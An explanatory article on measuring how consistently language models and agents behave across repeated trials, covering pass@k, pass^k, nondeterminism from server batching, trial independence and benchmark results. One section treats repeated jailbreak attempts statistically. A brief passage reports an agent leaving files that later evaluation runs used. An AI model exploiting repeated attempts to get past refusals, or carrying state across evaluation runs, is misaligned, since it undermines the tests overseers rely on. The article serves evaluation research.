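# Measuring how stable an AI model's behaviour is across repeated and adversarial trials

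## What stability means and why an average hides it

A large language model can answer the same request differently each time. Often the difference is harmless, since two summaries of an article can both be good while sharing almost no sentences. It matters when it changes the outcome, as when an assistant cancels the right booking on Monday and the wrong one on Tuesday. Stability is how consistently a model behaves across trials that should not change its behaviour. Researchers measure it by giving a model the same task many times, under conditions ranging from exact repetition to deliberate attack, and counting how often its behaviour stays the same.

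Stability needs its own metrics because the average success rate, the headline figure in most evaluations, can be the same for a model that is dependable on most of its tasks and one that is dependable on none.

### Why the same request gives different answers

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. "All" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software draws one of them at random in those proportions and adds it to the text. The model then uses the longer text to compute new probabilities for the next token, so an early draw changes the odds for everything that follows.

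Temperature, written τ, controls how much chance affects which token is chosen. The model gives each token i a raw score u(i), and the software converts the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(u(i)/τ). At τ = 1 the four words have the probabilities above. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and to 0.95 at τ = 0.1, while at τ = 10 the four words are almost equally likely. As τ approaches zero, the method becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token and in principle gives the same output every time. Jurafsky and Martin note that developers do not use greedy decoding with large models in practice, because the text it produces is generic and repetitive.

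Evaluators cannot always turn the temperature down either. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 can fail with an error if it sets the temperature. Long outputs also create many chances to sample a less likely token. If the most likely token had a probability of 0.99 at every step, a 500-token answer would consist entirely of most likely tokens less than 1% of the time. Most departures from those tokens change only the phrasing, but some change the outcome.

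### Tasks, trials and graders

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, gives plain definitions of the parts of a test. A task is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success, a trial is one attempt at it, and a grader is the logic that scores the attempt. (An agent is a model that works through a task with tools, over many steps.)

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 tasks that imitate business work such as refunds, bookings and claims, and ran each model 20 times on each task. In one insurance task, a customer asks for more time to pay an overdue $210. The company's policy allows her two payment arrangements in twelve months and she has already had two, so the assistant should refuse. In one trial, the assistant looked up her history, saw the two arrangements, granted a third and closed the case with a friendly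 confirmation. The grader, a program that compares the final state of the database with the correct one, marked the trial as a failure.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) defines the per-task success probability, p, as the expected result of a trial for one task, one fixed set-up of the agent and one grader. Outcomes can vary across repeated trials while p stays the same. We cannot observe p directly, but if c of n recorded runs succeed, c/n is an estimate of it.

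Because p depends on the whole setup, a stricter grader lowers it even when the work stays the same. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 45 financial auditing tasks, with about ten checks on each finished document. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 96% of the checks on average, but it passed every check on a document in only 69% of trials.

### Three questions about the same behaviour

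Suppose the assistant does refuse the third payment extension. Consistency is whether it refuses again when the same customer sends the same message from a fresh start. Robustness is whether it still refuses when the customer rewords the request or mentions the overdue bill only in passing, and also when the customer invents a manager's approval or keeps trying new stories until one works. Ordinary customers vary their wording without meaning anything by it, so the typical result matters for rewording. The weakest point matters more under attack, because an attacker is looking for the version that succeeds.

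Good results on one question do not carry over to the others, and experiments sometimes mix the questions. In tests by Li and colleagues, another language model played the customer, and its phrasing varied between trials. The 20 runs of a task were therefore not pure repetition, and Li and colleagues describe their figures as robustness to a range of user interactions. Rabanser and colleagues, whose scheme Milletarì and Kundu cite, divide the reliability of agents into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Stability covers the first two.

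### Two assistants with the same average

Take one task with success probability p, and run k independent trials. The chance that all of them succeed is p multiplied by itself k times:

all-of-k = p^k

The chance that every trial fails is (1 − p)^k by the same reasoning. At least one success is the only alternative to that, so

any-of-k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 0.75, the example in Anthropic's guide, three trials all succeed about 42% of the time, and at least one succeeds about 98% of the time. Averaging the any-of-k chance over the tasks in a test gives the metric pass@k, and averaging the all-of-k chance gives pass^k. With k = 1 both reduce to pass@1, the plain average success rate. (Estimating them from a limited number of runs takes more care.)

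Two imaginary assistants both have a pass@1 of 0.80. Assistant A succeeds with probability 0.8 on every task, while Assistant B always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and never on the rest.

| k | A: pass@k | A: pass^k | B: pass@k and pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| 8 | above 0.999 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| 20 | above 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

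Given four tries at a task, A almost always gets it right at least once, but gets it right every time in only 41% of cases. B's success rate on both measures is the same however many tries it gets.

A and B are also the two extremes for a given pass@1. Raising a probability to the power k cannot increase it, so pass^k can never exceed pass@1, and the two are equal only when every task has p of 0 or 1, as with B. Because the curve p^k bends upwards, the mean of p^k for a given average is smallest when all tasks share the same p, as with A. If we know only that pass@1 is 0.80, pass^4 could therefore be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.80, and pass@4 anywhere from 0.80 to 0.998.

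By the same reasoning, as k grows over a set of tasks, pass^k falls only to the share of tasks the model never fails, and pass@k rises only to the share it can ever solve. A common simplification, found in Anthropic's guide, is that pass@k approaches 100% by k = 10 while pass^k falls to 0%. This is roughly right for a single task with a middling p.

Real models come close to both patterns. In the results of Li and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a pass@1 of 58.3% and Kimi-K3, a model with downloadable weights, has 57.4%. Their uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely, so the average alone gives no basis for choosing between them. Yet GPT-6 Astra solved 231 of the 507 tasks (46%) in all 20 runs and 147 in none, while Kimi-K3 solved 68 (13%) in all 20 and only 31 in none. Kimi-K3 therefore solved 94% of tasks at least once, compared with 71% for GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-6 Astra's 58% were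 spread evenly across tasks, as A's 80% is, its chance of solving a given task in all 20 runs would be about 2 in 100,000.

The same contrast appears in *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning in data analysis, where three models each attempted a 45-task exam ten times. On the tasks graded pass or fail, GPT-6 Astra's pass@k and pass^k curves stay nearly flat and close together. For GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B, the curves are far apart by k = 5, as pass@k climbs towards GPT-6 Astra's level and pass^k drops. According to *Claw-Eval* (2026), a wide gap between the two metrics means that a model can complete a task sometimes but not consistently. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) likewise links a low pass^k relative to pass@k to success that depends heavily on chance exploration.

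The average is still useful for predicting the total number of failures. A firm that sends each assistant a thousand different tasks, once each, should expect about 200 failures from either. But the firm can do different things about those failures. It can learn which tasks B fails and keep them for its staff, since retrying them wastes money. A could fail any task, so all its work needs checking, but when somebody notices a failure, a second attempt usually succeeds.

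### The mirror image in safety tests

In a safety test the attacker is the one who benefits from repeated tries. Let "success" mean that the model behaves safely, for example by turning down a harmful request, and let p be the chance that it does so on one attempt. The attacker's chance per attempt is 1 − p, and one lapse is enough. Putting 1 − p into the any-of-k rule gives

1 − (1 − (1 − p))^k = 1 − p^k

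The attack success rate at k attempts is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of k attempts draws out the forbidden behaviour. It equals 1 − pass^k, where pass^k is the average chance, across requests, that the model avoids the behaviour on all k attempts. This holds even if the behaviour is much easier to draw out with some requests than with others, because the average of 1 − p^k is one minus the average of p^k, where p is the chance that the model avoids the behaviour on a single attempt. Milletarì and Kundu also swap success and failure to extend their formula for the statistical error of pass^k to pass@k.

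If the figures for A and B are refusal rates, a single attempt gets past either assistant 20% of the time. Four attempts get past A 59% of the time and twenty attempts 99%, while B gives way on the same fifth of requests however often the attacker asks. Even a model that refuses any given request 99% of the time has a 63% chance of giving way at least once in 100 independent attempts. These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, so an attacker who learns from each refusal should do better.

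### Which rule fits which use

The any-of-k rule suits work where a checker can pick out the good attempt. A programmer can ask for ten versions of a function, run them against a set of tests and keep one that passes. The failures waste some computing time. The all-of-k rule suits work where every attempt takes effect, such as paying refunds or changing bookings, because a later success does not undo an earlier mistake. Anthropic likewise recommends pass@k when one success is enough and pass^k when users need the agent to succeed every time.

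Kimi-K3's 94% at 20 attempts depends on graders that hold the correct final database for every task. A company answering real customers has no such answer key, so it would need another way to check which attempts succeeded. Failures can be hard to spot, because Li and colleagues found that many failed trials ended cleanly after valid changes to the records, as the third payment extension did. For this work, the 94% therefore describes solutions that the model can produce rather than a service that a customer could get. Further training might make those solutions more frequent, though Milletarì and Kundu caution that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what training achieves.

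Auditing is an intermediate case, because a qualified reviewer can check the output, but this takes time. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of trials but passed all eight runs on only 44% of tasks, while Claude Fable 5.1 passed 66% of trials and all eight runs on only 31% of tasks. Having an auditor review eight drafts would probably use up much of the time saved by using the model. Huang and colleagues conclude that the work still needs professional review.

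### Stable and wrong

Stability is separate from quality. Assistant B fails the same fifth of its tasks every time, and a model that complied with every harmful request would also be perfectly consistent. On the B-divert tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage data analysis, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, meaning they got no task right on all three attempts. Agents that succeed occasionally could also score zero, but the benchmark's analysis found that the failures recurred across attempts.

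The 147 tasks that GPT-6 Astra failed in all 20 trials are a clearer case. According to Anthropic's guide, a task that a strong model never passes is most often broken, but broken tasks that no assistant could pass can't explain most of these failures. Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 of the 507 tasks at least once, so it passed at least 116 of these 147.

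## Setting up the trials

The success probability p applies only to a fixed set-up. If the provider updates the model halfway through a test, or the database still contains a booking from the previous trial, later trials estimate a different p, and no metric can correct for this afterwards. Evaluators therefore decide before the first trial what to keep fixed, what to let vary and what to record.

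To test consistency, the evaluator holds constant everything they can except the model's own sampling. They can let other things vary if those would also vary in real use, such as the simulated customers' phrasing in the tests by Li and colleagues.

| Part of the set-up | Across trials | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Fix | Exact version; numerical format of the weights |
| Sampling settings | Fix | Temperature, output limit, any random seed |
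| Prompt and tools | Fix | Full text; tool versions |
| Simulated user | Fix its model and instructions; its wording may vary | Version; every message it sends |
| Starting state of the environment | Fix | A fingerprint of the data; the environment's clock and random seed |
| Server | Usually outside the evaluator's control | Serving software and version, cache settings, time of each request |

The trials also need a rule for when to grade them. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, replayed the same recorded actions 200 times against a service that saved a change after a delay of up to a quarter of a second. Grading as soon as the agent stopped gave 50 successes, and grading after the service had finished gave 200. With a service like that, variation in the delay could be mistaken for instability in the model.

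### Why temperature zero still gives different outputs

A model that always picks the most likely token can still give different text for the same prompt, because its scores differ very slightly from one request to the next. These differences come from the way computers add.

Models calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of significant digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different results.

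A common explanation for the changing order is that the many cores of a graphics chip finish their work in an unpredictable sequence. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, rejects this for language models. Repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip gave exactly the same result each time. The company traces the variation to batching instead:

1. A server collects requests from many users and processes them together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is.
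2. With a large batch, each core can take one request and do its additions alone. With a small batch some cores would stand idle, so the software splits one long sum among several cores and then combines the parts.
3. The new grouping changes the rounding, so the same request gets slightly different scores in a small batch and a large one.
4. Where two tokens are almost tied, the slight difference can reverse their order, and the model continues from a different text.

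The user can't see any of this because other users' requests are hidden. To measure the effect, the company gave Qwen3-235B, a model with downloadable weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

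All 1,000 answers were identical when the software added numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. This method is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the fastest repeatable version took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode built on the same method in SGLang, a program for running models on servers. An evaluator who reaches a model through another company's servers usually can't choose whether those servers use this method.

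Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured how non-determinism affects test results. They ran five models ten times on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed. On 100 college mathematics questions, with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o did not produce identical text across all ten runs for any question, and it chose the same answer every time on only half of them. It got 88% of the questions right at least once and 44% right every time. On an easier task, judging whether a set of directions leads back to the starting point, it gave the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of questions.

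Longer outputs tended to agree less, as we would expect if each extra token is another chance for a near-tie. When Atil and colleagues ran one of the models, Llama-3-8B, on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, its outputs were identical every time. This fits the batching explanation, though they could not inspect the commercial servers to confirm it.

Prefix caching also causes small differences. The server stores its calculations for the opening of a prompt and reuses them when another request begins the same way. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which identifies models from the answers they give, treats this as harmless because the probabilities stay the same. But *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that some answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, even where the overall score showed no net change, and that storing the weights at lower precision amplified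 the effect. Both can be true, because a rounding-sized shift barely alters the odds of a random draw but can change which option ranks first when two are nearly tied. *Same Request, Different Answer* concludes that some of the variation that evaluators attribute to the model may come from the server, so the table above includes the cache settings.

### How small differences become different outcomes

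*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* traced the effects of such small differences across 60,000 runs of coding agents. It tested three models, each in two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results) and at two temperatures, and ran each combination ten times on each of 500 tasks. The tasks come from SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark in which an agent must fix a reported problem in real software.

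Pairs of runs typically diverge within the first 1% of their length. For the model DeepSWE-preview in one scaffold, the median divergence came at the 5th token at temperature 1 and at the 56th at temperature 0. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 shared their first 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, which broke the program. The other searched the whole folder, found the right place and passed.

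Across ten runs with identical settings, the gap between the highest and lowest overall scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. A lead of two or three points between agents that have each run once may therefore be luck. The overall score is far more stable than the results on individual tasks, because tasks lost in one run tend to be offset by others gained. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview's ten scores all lay between 31.6% and 37.0%, but with five tries at each task, it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once and only 15.5% every time.

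To find the splits that change the answer and not only its wording, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, studied a deployed system that answers questions about products by searching the documentation, where the model itself decides what to search for and how often. They asked each of 739 questions ten times and checked whether the search results included a page known to hold the answer. On average, a run found the page for 61.5% of questions. At least one of the ten runs found it for 69.4%, and all ten did for 50.9%. The result therefore depended on the run for about 18% of questions, while for 31% the system never found the page at all. (A run can still answer correctly from another page, so these are not quite rates of correct answers.)

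Gupta and colleagues then compared the ten runs of each question in pairs. A language model judged that the two answers differed in substance in 8,092 of the 33,255 pairs, or 24%. In 44% of those, the runs first diverged in their searches, most often in how many searches the model launched at once in the first round. In only 18% did the runs follow the same path and differ only in the final text. Even so, 185 of these pairs contained factual contradictions. In one pair, for example, one answer was that users cannot reset a "production sandbox" and the other was that they can, with caution. The 44% and 18% figures depend on how different two searches must be to count as different, and the study used only one set of thresholds. Fixing the number of searches might make the answers more consistent, but nobody has tested that on this system.

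The task itself can also make results vary. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested agents that operate a desktop computer, changing one suspected cause of variation at a time. Their main measure was the share of tasks that an agent completed in all three runs. Cosmetic changes to the computer's environment lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's share from 61% to 56%, while Kimi K2.5's hardly changed. Rewriting each task's instructions to spell out what the grader would check had a larger effect, raising GPT-5's share from 45% to 58% and Claude's from 61% to 67%.

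They also gave each agent plans based on its own earlier runs. After two rounds, GPT-5's share had risen further, to 65%, but Claude's had fallen to 66%. Plans that change between runs therefore explain some of the variation, though a fixed plan helps only if it is good.

Part of the gain from clearer instructions is a general improvement in performance, since GPT-5's average success rate also rose, from 58% to 68%. But when an instruction has two reasonable readings, the agent will pass or fail depending on which one it happens to choose, and a repeated-run metric will count that as inconsistency in the agent. An evaluator can remove the ambiguity to isolate the model's own inconsistency, or leave it in because real requests are ambiguous too.

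### Temperature zero or the deployed setting

Testing at temperature zero does not reliably make scores steadier. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, the standard deviation across ten runs was never smaller at temperature zero than at the temperature the model's developer recommends, and for some agents it was larger. Temperature zero does reduce the role of chance in the model's choices, which makes it easier to trace a changed result to a changed prompt or tool.

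Setting the temperature to zero can also change how well a model performs. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero, in the same scaffold. Devstral-2, whose recommended temperature is only 0.2, solved 63.5% at that temperature and 63.8% at zero, a difference well within the noise. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues combined temperature zero with the batch-proof arithmetic described above. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 13% to 18% for the agent OpenCUA and from 15% to 21% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22% to 17% for an agent built on a small Qwen model. OpenCUA's average success rate under these conditions was 26%, higher than the 18% of tasks it completed in all three runs, so it still completed some tasks in one run and failed them in another. Because the model's own randomness had been removed, those differences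 presumably came from what was on the screen.

If runs were completely deterministic, every task would have a p of 0 or 1, and ten runs would contain no more information than one. The model would look perfectly consistent even on a task where its two leading options were almost tied and a trivial change to the request might reverse the result. A figure that users will rely on should therefore come from the settings they will use. Temperature zero is more useful for debugging, or as a second condition that shows how much of the variation comes from sampling.

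### Keeping the trials independent

Trials of a task are independent if the outcome of one has no effect on the outcome of another. The formula p^k assumes independence. Casheekar and Tangirala point out that an evaluator can still calculate pass^k when one trial influences the next, but that the result is no longer the chance that k independent trials all succeed.

Caching whole responses is the most direct way to lose independence between trials. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) describes evaluation software that stores each answer under a key computed from the prompt, model, provider, temperature and output limit. This saves money when developers re-grade old answers. But the key contains no trial number, so with caching on, a second trial with the same prompt and settings would return the first trial's answer.

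Assistant A from the previous section, with its 0.8 chance on every task, would then pass the same tasks in every trial, about 80% of them, and fail the rest, so it would look exactly like Assistant B. Turning the cache off or storing a separate answer for each trial prevents this. *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows* (2025) describes the second approach, using a cache that stores a sequence of independent answers to each prompt and can return the next one at each request.

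Counting the distinct responses to each task is a quick way to check that repeated runs are separate, because long answers drawn at a normal temperature should almost never match word for word. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) used this to confirm that two sets of runs were separate. Of 28,470 matched pairs of responses, 181 were identical for one model and 11 for another. Short answers often coincide by chance, and at temperature zero so do long ones, as the Feynman answers show. Response times help in those cases, because a stored answer comes back almost instantly. *One Token Is Enough* checked for both identical answers and fast responses. It found 2,040 cases in which a model gave the same answer every time at temperature 1. Only 14 of these also had unusually fast responses, and none was fast enough to suggest a stored answer.

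State left over from an earlier run can improve or worsen later results. In another replay by Casheekar and Tangirala, one run requested a change to a shared service, and a second run began after its own task data had been reset. In 150 of 200 pairs, the delayed change overwrote the value that the second run's grader checked, turning a success into a failure each time. Giving each run its own storage eliminated these failures, as did waiting for the change to finish, then resetting the service and checking the reset. Because the delays were deliberate, the experiment shows how this can happen but not how common it is.

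Casheekar and Tangirala cite a UK AI Security Institute report in which an agent left behind instructions and files that agents in later evaluation runs found and used. They also reviewed the public documentation of ten agent benchmarks. Eight clearly documented what they reset or deliberately kept between runs, but only three gave full evidence that their runs were separate.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends wiping the environment and reloading its starting data before every trial. If an agent has a memory, its notes and user profiles need to be reset too. The test in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) lets saved memories pass from a first chat to its follow-up within one run, but never to another run or to a parallel copy of the test. To check a reset, an evaluator can compute a hash (a short code that changes if the data changes) of the files and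 database before each trial and compare it with that of a clean copy. The evaluator can also run the trials in a different order. If the results depend on the order, that suggests data is carrying over between trials.

Two environments can have matching databases while their random-number generators are in different states. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded actions of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. When the generator started from the declared seed, 42 runs matched the original in printed output, database changes and verdict. Restarting the generator from that seed before every step raised this to 68. In most of the extra matches, the only earlier difference had been in the expiry times of login tokens. But in one case, two replays reached matching databases with their generators at different points, and the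 same password-reset request then wrote different data in each.

Every trial should use the same environment seed when the aim is to measure how much the model varies in an unchanging environment. The seed for the model's sampling should differ between trials, because on a server that applies it, reusing one seed makes the trials nearly identical, as a cache would. Evaluators should log both seeds for every trial. They can test whether the sampling seed works by running a few tasks repeatedly with one seed, then again with a new seed each time. If the number of distinct responses jumps, the seed works and has to change between trials.

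A simulated user's behaviour may drift during a test, perhaps because its provider updates the model or because it keeps earlier conversations in memory. If the drift lowers p from 0.9 to 0.7 halfway through, the runs will average 0.8, even though p was never 0.8. Fixing the simulated user's model version and clearing its memory remove the most likely causes. To check for any remaining drift, the evaluator can give the simulated user the same few half-finished conversations at the start and end of the test and compare its replies.

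A broader check is to compare the average success rate in the first and second halves of the trials, which can also reveal an unannounced change to the model under test or to the grader. This works best if the evaluator runs one trial of every task before starting the second round, and alternates between models when comparing them. Otherwise, a temporary server problem can affect only one model or one group of tasks.

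## Measures that require success every time

The evaluator runs each task n times, counts the c successes, and uses n and c to estimate pass@k and pass^k.

### Counting sets of runs

Suppose a model attempts a task five times and succeeds in runs 1, 2 and 4, so n = 5 and c = 3. For k = 2, we can list every pair of runs:

- both succeed: 1 and 2, 1 and 4, 2 and 4
- one succeeds: 1 and 3, 1 and 5, 2 and 3, 2 and 5, 3 and 4, 4 and 5
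- both fail: 3 and 5

Three of the ten pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for this task is 0.3. Nine contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.9.

The same count works for any numbers. Write C(n,k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are C(n,k) sets of k runs, of which C(c,k) contain only successes and C(n−c,k) contain only failures. For one task, therefore:

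pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

The evaluator then averages each result over the M tasks. If a task has fewer than k successes, no set of k runs can all be successes, so its pass^k estimate is zero. If n = k, there is only one set, so pass^k is the share of tasks that succeeded in every run, and pass@k is the share that succeeded at least once.

Using c/n for p instead of counting overstates pass^k and understates pass@k on average. It amounts to drawing runs with replacement, so one successful run can count as two successes. In the example, it gives 0.6² = 0.36 for pass^2 and 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 for pass@2.

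With many runs the binomial coefficients become very large (C(200,100) has 59 digits), so programs multiply fractions instead. In the example, the first run drawn is a success with probability 3/5, and if it is, the second is a success with probability 2/4. The product is again 0.3.

### Where the two measures come from

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced this way of estimating pass@k. Earlier researchers had generated exactly k programs per problem and checked whether any of them worked, which gave noisy results. Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs for each of 164 problems and estimated pass@k for k up to 100. Their model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100.

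Most of the benefit of the extra attempts came from having tests to identify a working program. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt. When it wrote a hundred programs for each problem and the problem's own tests were used to pick out a working one, it solved 77.5%. When the program with the highest average log-probability per token was chosen instead, without tests, it solved 44.5%.

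The best temperature also changed with k. For one of the smaller models it was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100, because a higher temperature produces more varied programs, and a more varied set is more likely to include one that works. A developer who tunes a model for pass@100 may therefore lower its pass@1, and pass^k can't be higher than pass@1. A comparison of pass@k and pass^k should use the same runs at the same settings.

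*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer service benchmark, introduced the measure pass^k. An agent helps a simulated customer with a shop order or flight booking while following the company's policy, and the grader checks the final database and whether the agent gave the customer any information they needed. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k because an agent dealing with customers needs to succeed every time.

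GPT-4o was the best of the 12 models that Yao and colleagues tested. On the 115 shop tasks it had an average success rate of 61.2%, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If it had had the same 61.2% chance of success on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%. If it had always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the rest, pass^8 would have stayed at about 61%. GPT-4o was between these two cases, with some tasks that it handled dependably and many where the result depended on chance. The agent ran at temperature zero and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so changes in the customer's wording probably account for part of the variation. Of 40 failed runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, 4 came from mistakes or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which they then corrected.

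### Allowing some failures

A study aid that solves the same algebra problem 15 times out of 16 may be good enough for its users, but those runs add nothing to its pass^16 score. In *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed G-Pass@k, which lets the evaluator choose how many failures to tolerate.

The evaluator sets a threshold θ, the share of the k runs that must succeed. (Liu and colleagues write it as τ, the symbol for temperature.) A set of k runs then needs at least ⌈θk⌉ successes, where the brackets mean rounding up. To build a set with exactly j successes, we choose j of the c successful runs and k − j of the n − c failed ones, which we can do in C(c,j) × C(n−c,k−j) ways. Adding these up for every j that meets the threshold gives

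G-Pass@k(θ) = Σ C(c,j) × C(n−c,k−j) / C(n,k), for j from ⌈θk⌉ to k

Take a task with 4 successes in 8 runs, and let k = 4. There are 70 sets of four runs:

| Successes in the set | Number of sets | Threshold θ | G-Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1/70 = 0.01 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.75 | 17/70 = 0.24 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.5 | 53/70 = 0.76 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.25 | 69/70 = 0.99 |
| 0 | 1 | – | – |

The first row is pass^4, because at θ = 1 all four runs must succeed. The row for θ = 0.25 is pass@4, because one success is enough. Any lower θ above zero gives the same result, because the required number of successes still rounds up to one. Liu and colleagues prove that, in general, G-Pass@k becomes pass@k as θ approaches zero.

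They also combine the stricter thresholds into a single score, mG-Pass@k:

mG-Pass@k = (2/k) × Σ G-Pass@k(i/k), for i from ⌈k/2⌉ + 1 to k

When k is even, this is the average of G-Pass@k over every threshold above one half. It is equivalent to scoring each set of k runs and averaging the scores. A set scores 0 if half or fewer of its runs succeed, and each further success adds an equal amount, up to 1 when all succeed. In the example, the 16 sets with three successes score 0.5 each and the single set with four scores 1, so mG-Pass@4 is 9/70, or about 0.13. When k is odd, the formula has too few terms and even a perfect model scores below 1 (0.8 at k = 5), so k should be even.

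Liu and colleagues tested models on LiveMathBench, a set of problems they collected from mathematics competitions and exams. They ran each problem 48 times and set k to 16. The models are now old, but the results show how much the threshold matters. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Greedy | At least 8 of 16 | At least 12 of 16 | All 16 | mG-Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 81.1 | 83.6 | 79.1 | 69.5 | 77.6 |
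| QwQ-32B-Preview | 72.7 | 74.9 | 65.8 | 40.1 | 61.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.1 | 55.9 | 47.3 | 31.0 | 44.3 |
| Mistral Large | 41.6 | 39.4 | 37.1 | 32.9 | 36.4 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro did much better than Mistral Large when half the runs had to succeed, but slightly worse when all of them had to. The gap between DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview was 9 points at the loosest of these thresholds and 29 points at the strictest.

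The greedy column comes from one answer at temperature zero, while the others come from sampled runs. Liu and colleagues emphasise DeepSeek R1's fall from 81.1% to 69.5%, but that fall reflects both the change of settings and the requirement to succeed repeatedly. The fall from 83.6% to 69.5% is a cleaner comparison because both figures come from the same runs.

The gap was wider on harder problems. On 45 problems from a demanding American school competition, OpenAI's o1-mini was right 60.3% of the time on average, but it scored 15.6% when all 16 attempts had to be correct.

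Dividing pass^k by pass@k gives another combined measure, which Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) call stability in *Sequent-Prover*. They trained small models to solve problems with the help of a logic-checking program and ran each model four times on 7,254 problems. Before training, their smallest model had a pass^4 of 0.641 and a pass@4 of 0.970, a ratio of 0.66. After training, its ratio was 0.92. When n = k, as here, the ratio is the share of problems solved at least once that the model solved every time.

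### Current models on business tasks

The largest current set of repeated runs comes from ThinkingBox-Bench, the benchmark by Li and colleagues that supplied the earlier contrast between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3. It now covers 18 models, each run 20 times on all 507 tasks. Microsoft's first post about the benchmark covered only 12 models, so rankings taken from it are out of date. The table lists eight of the 18 models in order of average success. The ratio is the all-20 share divided by pass@20.

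| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | All 20 runs | Ratio | Cost per success | Cost per all-20 task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 0.60 | $0.475 | $13.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% | 0.28 | $0.131 | $6.80 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 16.2% | 0.19 | $0.127 | $9.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 20.1% | 0.23 | $0.265 | $15.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% | 0.64 | $0.291 | $7.45 |
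| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% | 0.14 | $0.242 | $20.68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% | 0.08 | $0.177 | $24.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 56.2% | 13.8% | 0.25 | $0.768 | $35.69 |

The models' ranking depends heavily on the measure. Of the 18 models, GPT-6 Astra is fifth on pass@1, eleventh on pass@20 and second on tasks solved in all 20 runs. Claude Opus 5 is first on pass@1 and on tasks solved in all 20 runs, but ninth on pass@20, where Kimi-K3 is first. GPT-5.4 is about a point behind Claude Opus 5 on average, which is well within the uncertainty, but it solved 128 tasks in all 20 runs, compared with 241 for Claude Opus 5.

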